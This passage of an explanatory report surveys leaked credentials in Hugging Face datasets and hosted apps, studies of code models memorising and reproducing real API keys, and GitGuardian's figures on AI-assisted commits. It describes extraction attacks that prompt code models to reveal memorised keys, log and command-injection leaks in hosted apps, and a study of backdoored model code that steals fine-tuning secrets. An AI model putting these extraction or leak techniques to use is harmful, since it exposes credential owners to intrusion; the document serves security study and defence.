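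Across the whole scan, 44% of the live credentials, or about 97,000, were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. Of those 19,380, 99.3% had passed through one of the large collections of scraped material. Some of the duplication comes from uploading the same data twice. Two nearly identical versions of a dataset called stack-edu shared all 19,977 of their live keys, about a fifth of the credentials in more than one dataset.

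The share of credentials copied from elsewhere must be higher than 44%, and may be much higher, because a key copied from GitHub into a single dataset falls in the other 56%, along with the original leaks. Ayrey gives no overall figure for copied credentials.

Truffle Security's totals for GitHub and Hugging Face shouldn't be added together, because many keys in the datasets were copied from GitHub and may well be counted in both.

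Copied keys can keep working for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) draws on 64,024 AWS keys that the company had found in Hugging Face datasets, GitHub histories and other public places. The keys appeared 431,875 times, or about seven times each on average. When the company retested 10,616 of them in August 2026, 88% still worked, and the median age of the working keys was five years. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 19% of AWS keys that Demir and colleagues found live on websites, because Truffle Security's collection included only keys that worked when the company first found them, and so left out any that their owners had already revoked.

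Reaching the owners is the main difficulty. Lasso found 1,681 tokens, all from one service that supplied an email address for each. Truffle Security found 221,303 credentials from many services, and Ayrey considers emailing each owner unrealistic. The company sent its most serious findings to the people affected and contacted the issuing services about the rest, because a service can revoke thousands of its own keys at once.

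### Hosted apps

A Space runs code, so it can leak credentials in more ways than a dataset can. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public apps, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 938,602 were Hugging Face Spaces. The rest were on Replicate and ModelScope, which also host AI apps.

The researchers searched for hard-coded credentials in the apps' source code and container images, which package an app with the software it needs to run. About 76% of the Spaces had a container image that anyone could download. With a scanner called KeySentinel, the researchers found 3,418 distinct credentials in 4,846 apps, or 0.5% of the apps. They do not report testing whether the credentials worked, so some may not have been live.

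Most of these credentials were in source code, including 2,934 in the code of 3,209 Spaces. The container images of Spaces contained 357, and those of Replicate apps contained 393. RSA private keys were the largest group (662), followed by keys for the Chinese cloud provider Aliyun (145) and Hugging Face tokens (125).

Container images can spread credentials much as datasets do. Developers often build an image on top of an existing one, and the new image inherits the old one's files. The image of an official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps. The developers of those apps could rebuild their images without the token, but only Replicate could revoke it.

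Gu and colleagues conclude from the many hard-coded credentials remaining in Spaces that Hugging Face's scanning has significant gaps. However, the scanner may have found some of these credentials and the owners may have ignored the warnings. According to Ayrey, Hugging Face emails people about working credentials in their repositories, but many never act on the emails.

Saving a credential in the settings instead of the code did not always keep it private. About 14% of the Spaces used credentials stored this way. Hugging Face records the messages a running app prints in a log, and some apps printed their credentials. The website showed the log button only to the app's developer, but Hugging Face's API issued an access token for any public Space to anyone who asked, and that token opened the log. Hugging Face hid its own tokens in these logs but left other services' keys readable.

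To find such leaks, Gu and colleagues traced how each stored credential moved through an app's code and checked whether it could reach a command that writes to the log. This flagged 936 Spaces. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed leaks in 94, or 18.8%. The false alarms included apps that printed only the first five characters of a key. If the same rate holds for the rest, about 176 of the 936 Spaces leaked a credential. The researchers also checked 100 unflagged apps that looked risky and found two log leaks that the method had missed.

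Visitors' credentials can leak in the same way, because some apps ask visitors to enter their own keys. The researchers found 9,372 apps that log what visitors type. They used a language model to classify the input boxes by their names and labels, and identified 138 apps that log credentials such as OpenAI keys. A visitor could revoke the key, but is unlikely to know that the app has logged it.

Some apps had flaws that could let a visitor take the credentials stored in the app's settings by entering a command that reveals them. The researchers flagged 1,442 places where an app might run a visitor's text as a command on its own machine. They checked 300 of these and confirmed 83.

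Another 65 apps relied on a password written in their own code, where anyone could look it up. One was a Wichita State University tool that helps students choose a major. Its password protected a page with the information students had submitted.

The researchers reported the problems to the three sites and sent 643 emails to app owners. Hugging Face fixed several, but the logs were still open when the researchers wrote the paper, so they did not mention the logs to the app owners.

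### Model repositories and storage buckets

The three studies looked at different parts of Hugging Face and counted different things:

| Source | Where they looked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado | Searches of Hugging Face and GitHub, 2023 | Live Hugging Face tokens | 1,681 |
| Ayrey | Hugging Face datasets | Live credentials of all types | 221,303 in 6,003 datasets |
| Gu and colleagues | Apps on three sites, 2024–2025 | Detected hard-coded credentials | 3,418 in 4,846 apps |

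No comparable count exists for Hugging Face's millions of model repositories. These consist mostly of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but they can also contain scripts and configuration files where a developer might leave a key. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* describes a scanner that could be used for such a count, since it can search models, datasets, Spaces and the discussions attached to them.

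*Hey, Your Secrets Leaked!* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest substitute, a broader study of more than 80 million files from many sources. According to Gu and colleagues, it found API keys embedded in AI models as well as in ordinary software. It was not a survey of Hugging Face, so it gives no share of model repositories to compare with the 0.7% for datasets.

Another gap is storage buckets, a newer Hugging Face feature for storing files separately from the model, dataset and Space repositories. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, wrote the code that lets TruffleHog scan them. Ayrey says that Truffle Security has already used it and found "a vast quantity of new keys", but gives no number and promises a further post. As of 5 December 2026, the company's blog, *The Dig*, listed no post with a title about Hugging Face's storage buckets or the 393 gigabytes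 of personal data.

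## Remembered or invented: whether code models repeat real credentials

Language models learn to write code partly from public repositories and web pages, so leaked credentials can end up in their training data. Many AI developers train on Common Crawl, a web archive in which Truffle Security found 11,908 live keys in 2025. But a model cannot repeat most of the text in its training data, so a key in the archive may never appear in any model's output. Researchers who tested models directly extracted real keys, though fewer than one would expect from the best-known figures.

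### Three kinds of key-like output

Suppose a developer types `api_key = "demo_live_` and a coding assistant, an AI system that suggests or writes code, finishes the line. It could add one of three things:

- `k7Qz9xTb`, a remembered key. This is the rest of Ana's real key, which the model memorised from her public repository.
- `m4Rw8pLc`, an invented key. It has the right format, but the translation service never issued it.
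- `YOUR_KEY_HERE`, a placeholder, which marks where the developer's own key should go.

Only a memorised key could give anyone access. Most placeholders are easy to recognise because they contain words or obvious patterns, but some look random. Companies print sample keys in their documentation and tutorials copy them, so a model may memorise and exactly reproduce a key that was never secret.

If a model's output exactly matches a real key, luck is not a plausible explanation. An AWS Access Key ID has sixteen characters after its prefix, each from an alphabet of 36, which allows 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, combinations. If a billion such keys existed and a model printed a billion random ones, the chance of even one match would be about one in eight million. This assumes that the characters are random and that the model did not copy the key from the prompt or from a file it had read.

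A memorised credential is usable only if the model reproduces it exactly, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work. Other memorised code doesn't have to match exactly. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes generated programs that behave just like programs in the training data although the text differs.

Failing to find a match for a generated credential proves less than finding one. Few companies publish their training data, so researchers usually search GitHub for the string or test it with the service that would have issued it. A string that fails both checks is probably invented, but it could be an old key that its owner has removed from GitHub and revoked.

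The model's own probabilities are another clue to whether a key is real or invented. A language model writes text in fragments of one or more characters, and gives each possible next fragment a probability. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 real and 100 invented Google API keys from StarCoder2-15B, an open code model. With the real keys, the model was uncertain about the first few fragments, but by the tenth it gave the correct one a probability above 90%. With the invented keys, many of the probabilities at that point were spread evenly between 0 and 90%. Some invented keys also repeated the same characters, as in `AIzaSyA2-2-2-2`. Commercial assistants generally show only the finished text, so outsiders cannot check these probabilities.

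### How exposure measures memorisation

Training can make a model more likely to produce a key without making it likely enough for anyone to see. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure called exposure that can detect these weaker traces. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a sentence with a random part and add it to the training data. One of theirs was "The random number is 281265017". They call this planted secret a canary.
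2. After training, they calculate how probable the model finds each sentence that they could have planted. With nine random digits, there are a billion.
3. They sort the sentences from most to least probable. The canary's position in the list is its rank.

The exposure is then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. The canary ranked first out of a billion, so its exposure was log₂ 10⁹ − log₂ 1 = 29.9 bits, the maximum. If it had ranked 1,000th, the exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. A canary in the middle of the list scores 1 bit, which is what an unmemorised number would typically get.

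The second most likely number was 281265117, which differs from the planted number by one digit. The model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of this one. An ordinary user would still probably not have seen the planted number, because the model's most probable first digit was 0, so a program that always picked the most likely digit would have got the first one wrong. A more systematic search did recover the planted number.

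For longer secrets, the researchers estimate the exposure from a sample, because nobody can rank all 8 × 10²⁴ possible AWS keys. The estimate can slightly exceed the true maximum. In tests with about a billion possible secrets, the researchers could always recover the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31.

Exposure therefore has to be judged against the number of possibilities. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, by planting canaries among a billion word sequences. A canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10 bits. The model was about 1,000 times more likely to generate it than a random phrase, but still very unlikely to do so. If an AWS key had the same exposure, the model would still rank nearly 8 × 10²¹ other possible keys as more likely.

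The researchers also looked for secrets they had not planted. They used the emails of Enron, an energy company whose messages US regulators published, and trained a small model for each employee who had sent a Social Security or credit card number. They recovered three of the ten numbers they report.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same measure to codes planted in fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples used to adapt a finished model to a task. The measure can show that training made a code slightly more likely, even if the model never prints it.

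### From plausible keys to confirmed ones

For an early study, *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, a small open model for Python, without giving it any code to complete. CodeParrot's training data is public, so they could check for exact copies. They found 25 keys that were also in the training data, or one for every 800 outputs, along with 914 email addresses. They did not test the keys. One memorised passage contained a public server address with its username and password, which is all an intruder would need if the login still worked.

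*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of commercial assistants. The researchers removed credentials from public files and had six tools fill the gaps. They used 900 prompts covering 18 types of key. Four filters then discarded strings with the wrong format, too little randomness, obvious patterns or common words.

GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 strings that passed all four filters, about three per prompt, and Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. These strings were plausible keys but not necessarily real ones, because an invented key can also pass the filters. Later papers often drop this distinction. The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, describes the 2,702 strings as hard-coded credentials extracted from Copilot.

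Huang and colleagues checked whether keys worked, but only for three types, all of them test keys. Two keys worked, and both were samples from Stripe's documentation. The experiment found no working key that its owner had meant to keep secret, although it could have missed some among the unchecked types.

Nie and colleagues distinguished plausible keys from real ones more carefully. They took 1,200 code files, each containing one of six types of key, and gave five open models the lines leading up to the key. Using a method that steered the models towards memorised strings, they got 2,684 plausible keys from 6,000 attempts and confirmed 1,076 as real. The other 60% or so failed the check and were probably invented.

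The total of 1,076 confirmed keys may count some keys more than once, because it adds up the results of five models and several of them may have reproduced the same key. A key counted as real if the issuing service accepted it or if it appeared on GitHub as more than a usage example, so the total mixes live keys with keys that may have stopped working years ago.

Many of the keys were also of little use to an intruder. The largest group was Stripe test keys, which cannot move real money. Some of these may be documentation samples, since Stripe accepts some of those. Three of the other five types, Google OAuth IDs and the public halves of Tencent and Alibaba cloud keys, give no access on their own.

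### What "47% extracted" means

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, report extracting 47% of their samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, a code model with 16 billion parameters. This does not mean that the model had memorised 47% of its training data or of the credentials in it.

The researchers started with Python files that had at least five copies on GitHub and took a passage of 150 fragments from each. They gave the first 100 fragments to a smaller model of the same family and kept the passage only if that model reproduced the final 50 exactly. They chose 1,000 of these passages at random and gave each model only the 50 fragments just before the ending. The largest model reproduced 471 of the 1,000 endings.

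The denominator is therefore 1,000 passages that a smaller, related model had already memorised. If the smaller model had reproduced one passage in every hundred, those 1,000 would represent 100,000 passages, and the larger model's 471 successes would be about 0.5% of them. The larger model would probably also have memorised some passages that the smaller one failed to reproduce, so the true share would be somewhat higher.

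Few of the samples contained credentials. Most were ordinary program logic, and the researchers mention one example with API keys, which anyone could find with a search engine. But 135 of the samples were dictionaries and similar lists of data, where developers often store settings and keys. The largest model reproduced 69% of these, compared with 44% of the program logic. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that models fall back on memorising such data because it has little general pattern to learn. The same reasoning would apply to random keys, which have no pattern.

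### Repetition, model size and duplicates

A model is more likely to memorise a string that appears often in its training data. Yang and colleagues found a strong correlation between how many times a passage occurred in the training data and how many times CodeParrot produced it. Memorisation depends on how often the string appears relative to the rest of the data. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a translation model fully memorised a canary that appeared four times among 100,000 sentence pairs, whereas 10,000 copies were not enough in the far larger Smart Compose data. A key that spreads from one public dataset to many others may therefore be easier to extract from a model trained on those datasets combined.

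Larger models memorise more. The table shows how many of the 1,000 preselected samples different models reproduced in the tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Samples reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono | 0.36 billion | 10% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 2.8 billion | 30% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 7.1 billion | 38% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16 billion | 47% |
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 31% |
| CodeGen2 | 6.9 billion | 12% |

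Model size only partly explains how many samples each model reproduced. CodeParrot reproduced more than twice as many as CodeGen2, which is over four times as large. The CodeGen-Mono models went through three rounds of training, and the same Python file may have appeared in each. The test also favored these models because one of them was used to select the samples.

Removing duplicate files had little effect in the one comparison that Al-Kaswan and colleagues made, though it should help. They tested two versions of Pythia, a family of general language models, on ordinary text. The largest model reproduced 73% of the preselected passages when trained on data with duplicates and 72% when its developers had removed them. One possible reason is that the developers removed only duplicates of whole documents, so a passage that appeared in many different documents stayed in, as would a key that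 appeared in fifty different scripts.

Overtraining, where a model is trained on the same data so many times that it gets worse at predicting new text, is not the main cause of memorisation. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, the canary's exposure peaked just when the model was best at predicting new text, and standard methods against overtraining did not prevent memorisation of the canary.

### Cleaning training data and filtering output

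The most direct remedy is to remove credentials before training. According to the 2024 survey, developers of the code model SantaCoder ran a scanner called detect-secrets over the training data and removed what it found. Others trained a model, StarPII, to find secrets more accurately, then removed what it detected.

Removing credentials from training data can only be as thorough as the scanner used to find them, and none of the scanners that Basak and colleagues tested found every credential or avoided false alarms. A developer who deletes everything a scanner flags will lose some harmless code and still miss some credentials. Carlini and colleagues recommend cleaning the data but do not consider it sufficient.

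Cleaning private data is no easier. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) cites an investigation by Canadian privacy regulators, which found sensitive information in the conversations OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the model, so the credentials don't have to be found first. It does this by capping each example's influence and adding random noise during training. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it reduced a canary's exposure from 31 bits to about 3 or less. The most accurate of the protected models had about 10% higher error than the unprotected one, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. Li and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used it against code planted to make a model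 memorise secrets. It stopped the theft completely, but the model lost more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning should have brought.

A company can also filter the output, for example by blocking text that matches known code. Copilot has such a filter, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe it as relatively easy to bypass. Filtering also leaves the memorised key in the model's weights, so it offers no protection against anyone who can run the model without the filter.

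### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

The results for Copilot and CodeWhisperer date from 2023, and the models behind such assistants have changed since. The newest test of deployed models, *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), shows six keys from three models. OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one key for the DeepSeek service, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two, and Qwen3-27B produced two for DeepSeek and one for Google.

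The researchers found all six on GitHub, which is strong evidence that the models had memorised them. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the keys worked. A key found on GitHub could also be a sample key that many tutorials share. The six are examples from a single prompt, so they show that models of this generation can still repeat keys, but not how often they do.

No comparable test appears to exist for the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Their developers may clean training data better than developers of earlier models did, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the data.

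Zhao and colleagues also measured a rate in a controlled experiment, though for a different situation. They created 100 keys for each of five services and fine-tuned three open models on code containing them. When given slightly altered versions of the same code, the models returned an average of 28 to 44 of the 100 keys per service. The models recovered more than half of the Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys.

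A more elaborate method recovered a few more keys but also generated many invented ones. When the code was only slightly altered, about 24% of the plausible Google keys and about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real. Most of the plausible strings were therefore false, even for models that had definitely learned real keys.

### Was the key already public?

One objection to these experiments is that a model reveals nothing new when it repeats a key from GitHub, because anyone could have found the key there. An intruder looking for working keys would do much better searching GitHub, where Truffle Security found more than half a million.

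The objection holds for most of the keys in these studies, but partly because of how researchers confirm a key. If they count a key as real only after finding it in public, every key they count will be public. They would classify a memorised key that is no longer online as invented, unless they also tested it with the issuing service and it still worked.

Some owners take leaked credentials offline without revoking them. If an AI developer had already copied the code for training, a model could output a working key that no longer appears in a GitHub search. None of these studies reports how often this happens.

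The objection does not apply to private data. A company might fine-tune a model on its internal code to teach it the company's conventions, and that code often contains hard-coded credentials. An employee or customer who can use the model but cannot read the repositories might then obtain a key that was never public.

The controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests this risk is realistic, though the rate it found is probably higher than in a normal project. Every training example contained a key, and the researchers prompted the models with close variants of the training code. Keys would be much rarer in ordinary company code, and a user might not know what text surrounds them.

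In either case, revoking the key is quicker than retraining the model, and it makes the memorised copy useless too.

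## Whether AI-assisted code contains more credentials

In 2025, public commits marked as co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained about twice as many credentials as the average commit, according to GitGuardian. By December the difference had disappeared. A model can repeat a key from its training data, but a credential in an assisted commit may have a more ordinary source. The developer may have typed it or pasted it into the chat, or the assistant may have made up a password to get the program running.

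### Three claims that sound alike

SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reported GitGuardian's result. The headline describes what assistants do, but GitGuardian counted credentials in commits. People who say that AI assistants leak credentials may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Assisted commits contain more credentials | The same scan of assisted and unassisted commits |
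| The assistant wrote the credentials | A record of who wrote each line, or a test in which the assistant writes all the code |
| The same developer working alone would have leaked fewer | An experiment that gives an assistant to some developers and not to others, or a comparison of the same developers before and after they start using one |

Suppose Ana pastes her translation key into a settings file, then asks a coding agent to write the rest of the script and commit everything. A scan will find a credential in an AI-assisted commit, although Ana put it there herself. If she had instead pasted the key into the chat and the agent had copied it into the script, the agent would have put it there. Neither commit would show what she would have done without an assistant, and she had none the first time she published her key.

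### Commits marked as co-written with Claude Code

Claude Code normally adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author and gives an Anthropic email address. GitGuardian used this line to identify assisted commits and found 22 in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. Over the whole year, these commits made up 0.4% of the public commits it scanned and contained 0.9% of the leaked credentials.

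GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of these commits leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all commits. Both percentages seem to be credentials per 100 commits, because the company's totals for the year work out at 1.48 credentials per 100 commits. Some commits contain several credentials, so the share of commits with at least one is probably lower.

Even if the doubling is accurate and the assistant caused all of it, Claude Code accounts for little of the year's total. The 0.4% of commits made with Claude Code would have contained about 115,000 credentials at the average rate, but they contained about 258,000. The extra 143,000 are 0.5% of all the credentials that GitGuardian found in 2025, and about 2% of the increase from 2024. However, Claude Code is only one of many assistants. GitGuardian also counts commits made with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Lovable, which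 builds web apps from written descriptions, but it gives a leak rate only for Claude Code.

The monthly rate for Claude Code rose to 31 credentials per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the rate for commits without a sign of AI use. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, level with the rate for those commits. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that either the model or the way people used it had improved. The release may have helped, but the fall seems to have begun earlier, because the company also describes a steady decline after July and August.

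The mix of users changed as well. Most of the people who made December's 2.16 million commits can't have been among the few who used Claude Code at the start of the year. If the later users were more careful, or worked on projects that needed fewer keys, the rate would have fallen without any change in the model.

### An annual rate higher than any month's

GitGuardian's annual and monthly figures for Claude Code are inconsistent. The annual rate is 3.2%, but the highest monthly rate, in August, is 3.1%. An annual rate is an average of the monthly rates, weighted by the number of commits, so it cannot be higher than the highest monthly rate.

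Rounding could explain a gap of 0.1 points, but the true gap is larger. December accounted for 2.16 million of roughly 7.76 million marked commits and had a rate of only 13 per 1,000. Even if every other month had matched the August peak, the annual rate would have been

(2.16 × 13 + 5.60 × 31) / 7.76 = 26 per 1,000, or 2.6%.

The methodology at the end of GitGuardian's report does not explain this. The difference between counting credentials and counting commits that contain one does not explain it either, because if 3.2% of commits had contained at least one credential, the monthly series would have to average at least 32 credentials per 1,000 commits.

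GitGuardian may have used different data for the two figures. It says it excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and it may have excluded more of them from the monthly series. The monthly baseline is also lower than the annual one, about 13 per 1,000 (31 divided by 2.4) compared with 15.

The monthly figures imply a ratio below two for the whole year, so the claim that Claude Code commits leaked twice as much "across 2025" is less certain than it looks.

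### Larger commits

From April onwards, the average Claude Code commit contained about twice as many lines as the average commit without AI. Differences in commit size affect the number of credentials per commit. If two developers each add the same 200 lines and one key, but one splits the work into two commits, that developer will have half as many credentials per commit.

Dividing by the number of lines removes most of the difference:

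| Period | Claude Code, credentials per 1,000 commits | Baseline | Ratio per commit | Ratio per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 32 | 15 | 2.1 | About 1.1 |
| August | 31 | About 13 | 2.4 | About 1.2 |
| December | 13 | About 13 | 1.0 | 0.5 or 1.0 |

The last column assumes that Claude Code commits were twice as long as the others. December has two possible values because GitGuardian contradicts itself. In one passage it says the sizes had evened out by the end of the year, and in another that Claude Code commits "remain consistently larger". If they were still twice as long in December, they had half as many credentials per line as the others.

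Counting credentials per line also has a weakness, because some lines are far more likely than others to contain a credential. An agent that generates 2,000 lines of tests makes its commit much longer without adding many places where a key could appear. The commit could then have few credentials per line even if the agent handled every key badly.

The number of credentials per line shows whether AI-assisted code contains more credentials for its length, but it doesn't account for how much code developers publish. If an assistant lets a developer publish twice as much code in a week, that developer may leak twice as many credentials even if the rate per line stays the same.

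### Who uses the assistant, and for what

The people who used Claude Code in 2025 may have differed from other developers in ways that affect leaks, such as having less experience. GitGuardian reports that 54% of active developers on public GitHub made their first commit in 2025. If newcomers leak more and were more likely to use Claude Code, the assisted commits would contain more credentials even if the assistant had no effect. But newcomers also wrote many of the other commits, and Claude Code, which began as a command-line tool, may have attracted more experienced programmers. GitGuardian does not break down the leak rate by experience.

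The type of project could matter more. A web app that uses a database, a payment service and a language model needs at least three credentials, while a library for sorting lists needs none. Developers also tend to add settings files in a new project's first few commits. If people mostly used Claude Code to start new apps, a fair comparison would be with other new apps, not with all of GitHub.

Another problem with the baseline is that it contains AI-written code. Code that a developer copies from a chatbot has no co-author line, and Claude Code users can turn the line off. *Agent or Human?* (2026) examines 7.8 million commits to see whether researchers can detect an agent's work without a signature. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which of five agents submitted a proposed change, scoring 97.2% on a measure that combines precision and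 recall. The paper warns that datasets of supposedly human code may include code from agents.

If AI use increases leaks, unmarked AI commits in the baseline would make the difference look smaller than it is. But they do not explain why the difference disappeared by December, because the baseline stayed at about 13 per 1,000 from August to December while the rate for Claude Code fell by more than half.

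GitGuardian could address some of these problems by comparing each developer's commits before and after their first use of Claude Code. This would largely control for differences in experience between developers, but not for changes in what they were building. In 2025 the company reported that repositories using AI assistants leaked credentials at a 40% higher rate, but that analysis also compared different projects.

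GitGuardian writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept, edit and push, and can tell an assistant to include a key. This is a reasonable description of commits that a person makes with an assistant's help, but it fits less well when an agent commits under its own account. In its methodology, GitGuardian puts those commits in a separate group and calls the AI tool their direct author.

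A developer who can reject any line of code may still leak more credentials with an assistant than without one, for example because there is more code to check. So the developer's control over the commit doesn't show what caused the leak.

### When the assistant writes all the code

Researchers can rule out the developer as the source of a credential by having the assistant write the whole program. Most tests of this kind count any credential written directly into the code, including invented ones, so a high count does not mean the assistant revealed anyone's secret.

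An API key invented by an AI assistant is useless because the provider never issued it, but an invented secret can work in a program that accepts whatever value the developer sets. Flask, a popular toolkit for building web apps in Python, uses a secret key chosen by the developer to sign the cookies that keep visitors logged in. If an assistant writes `SECRET_KEY = "dev-secret-123"` and the developer puts the app online unchanged, anyone who reads that key can forge a cookie and may be able to log in as another user.

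An assistant can also contribute to a leak without writing a credential. If it puts `api_key = "YOUR_KEY_HERE"` in the source code, a hurried developer will probably replace the placeholder with a real key. If the program instead reads the key from a setting on the developer's machine, the key is less likely to end up in a commit.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest test of this kind. The researchers gave GitHub Copilot unfinished programs and checked its suggestions for known security flaws. They used three of the programs to test for hard-coded credentials. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a newer version of Copilot. The table shows how many of the distinct, valid suggestions contained a hard-coded credential.

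| Task | Copilot in 2021 | Copilot in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a user is a moderator | 11 of 22 | 0 of 12 |
| The same, in a program that already reads its database login from settings outside the code | 1 of 22 | 0 of 25 |
| Connect to a database | 11 of 21 | 0 of 10 |

The first two rows are for the same task, so the drop from 11 to 1 probably comes from the surrounding code. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good practice in one part of a program makes a model more likely to continue with good practice, because good practices tend to occur together in its training data. Bad practice may carry over in the same way, so a developer who has already hard-coded one password could lead the assistant to hard-code the next.

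The zeros for 2023 look like a complete cure, but the two studies did not detect credentials in the same way. The search rules from 2021 no longer worked with the newer version of the scanning software, so Majdinasab and colleagues used other rules for the same flaw. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the rules. (Their paper also gives the 2021 result for the database task as 1 of 22 instead of 11 of 21, which makes the earlier version look better than it was.)

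Later results show that the problem continued after 2023. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) examined 567 short Python programs, 81 from each of seven tools, most of which used models from 2024. It found 82 hard-coded credentials, many of them Flask secret keys.

The number varied greatly by tool. Google's Gemini wrote 24 and IBM's watsonx 21, followed by Perplexity with 13, GPT-4o with 10, Claude 3 with 8 and Phind-70B with 6. Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote none, although its programs were among the longest, so a tool can generate code without hard-coding credentials. CodeWhisperer did produce plausible keys when Huang and colleagues asked it to fill a gap where a key belonged.

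These tests have no human comparison group, so they show that an assistant can write credentials into code, but not whether a programmer given the same tasks would have written more or fewer. The tasks are also short and come without the rest of a project, and Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that this context matters a great deal.

### Asking for secure code

*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether instructions can prevent AI models from hard-coding credentials. Ansible is a tool that sets up servers from code, and a role is a reusable set of that code. Ansible's Vault feature encrypts the credentials a role needs.

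The researchers first asked 16 models for a role that installs the web server Tomcat and an administration page, without mentioning security. None of the models used Vault, and the researchers found credentials written directly into the generated code.

They then gave the same models a much longer prompt, with rules from Ansible's guidance and a published security standard. The rules included managing credentials through Vault and avoiding passwords in the code. Only four of the 16 models produced valid code that met the requirements, and all four used Vault: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large. The other 12 failed, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of following many requirements at once. Konala and colleagues do not report how many of those 12 still hard-coded credentials, so the instructions may have prevented hard-coding in more than four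 models.

This study included 119 human-written Tomcat roles from a public collection. Without security instructions, 15 of the 16 models scored below the roles' average for security. With the long prompt, the best model met 95% of the Tomcat security standard, while the best human role met 24%. The second comparison favours the model, because its prompt contained the standard and the people who wrote the public roles may not have been trying to meet it. Neither comparison is specific to credentials, and the study does not report separately how many of the human roles hard-coded them.

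Newer assistants also respond to detailed instructions, though the best evidence concerns other security features. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five assistants to write a Flask app with a login page. The models included GPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tried four approaches:

1. They asked for a working app without mentioning security.
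2. They asked for a "secure" app.
3. They added guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.
4. They gave the assistants the guidance again and asked them to check and correct their own code.

One of the features was locking an account after repeated failed logins. None of the five assistants included it in response to the basic request. One did when asked for a secure app, four did when given the NIST guidance, and all five did after checking their own work. Across all the features, asking for a "secure" app brought only modest and inconsistent gains.

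The researchers did not report whether the apps contained hard-coded credentials, even though every Flask app with a login needs a secret key. The NIST guidance in the prompt covered users' passwords and sessions, but not where the app should keep its own secrets. The study therefore does not show whether credentials followed the same pattern as account locking.

### Keys that reach the browser

A web app runs some of its code on a server and some in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can read it. If someone asks an AI assistant for a page that answers questions with a language model, the simplest version sends requests to the model straight from the browser, with the API key in the page's code. The page works, so a person who cannot read the code has no reason to suspect a problem.

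GitGuardian's analysis covers public commits, so it would miss many of these keys. The repository may be private, or the build tool may add the key later, as it had on some of the websites that Demir and colleagues scanned. They scanned websites in general, so their results do not give a rate for apps built with AI.

There is indirect evidence that more apps built with AI are leaking keys. Leaked credentials for Supabase, a service that provides ready-made databases for apps, rose by 992% in 2025, according to GitGuardian, which says that people who start programming with AI tend to favour services like this. But the increase may mostly reflect Supabase's growing popularity. Some Supabase keys are also meant to appear in the browser, and GitGuardian does not say how many of these it counted.

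A scan of apps built with AI could show how many expose keys. To find out whether they expose more keys than other apps, researchers would have to run the same scan on hand-written apps of a similar age and purpose. They would also need to test what each key allows, since a key in a web page may be there by design.

### From writing code to reviewing it

Assistants may also affect leaks by changing when developers think about security. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and none of these tasks mentioned security.

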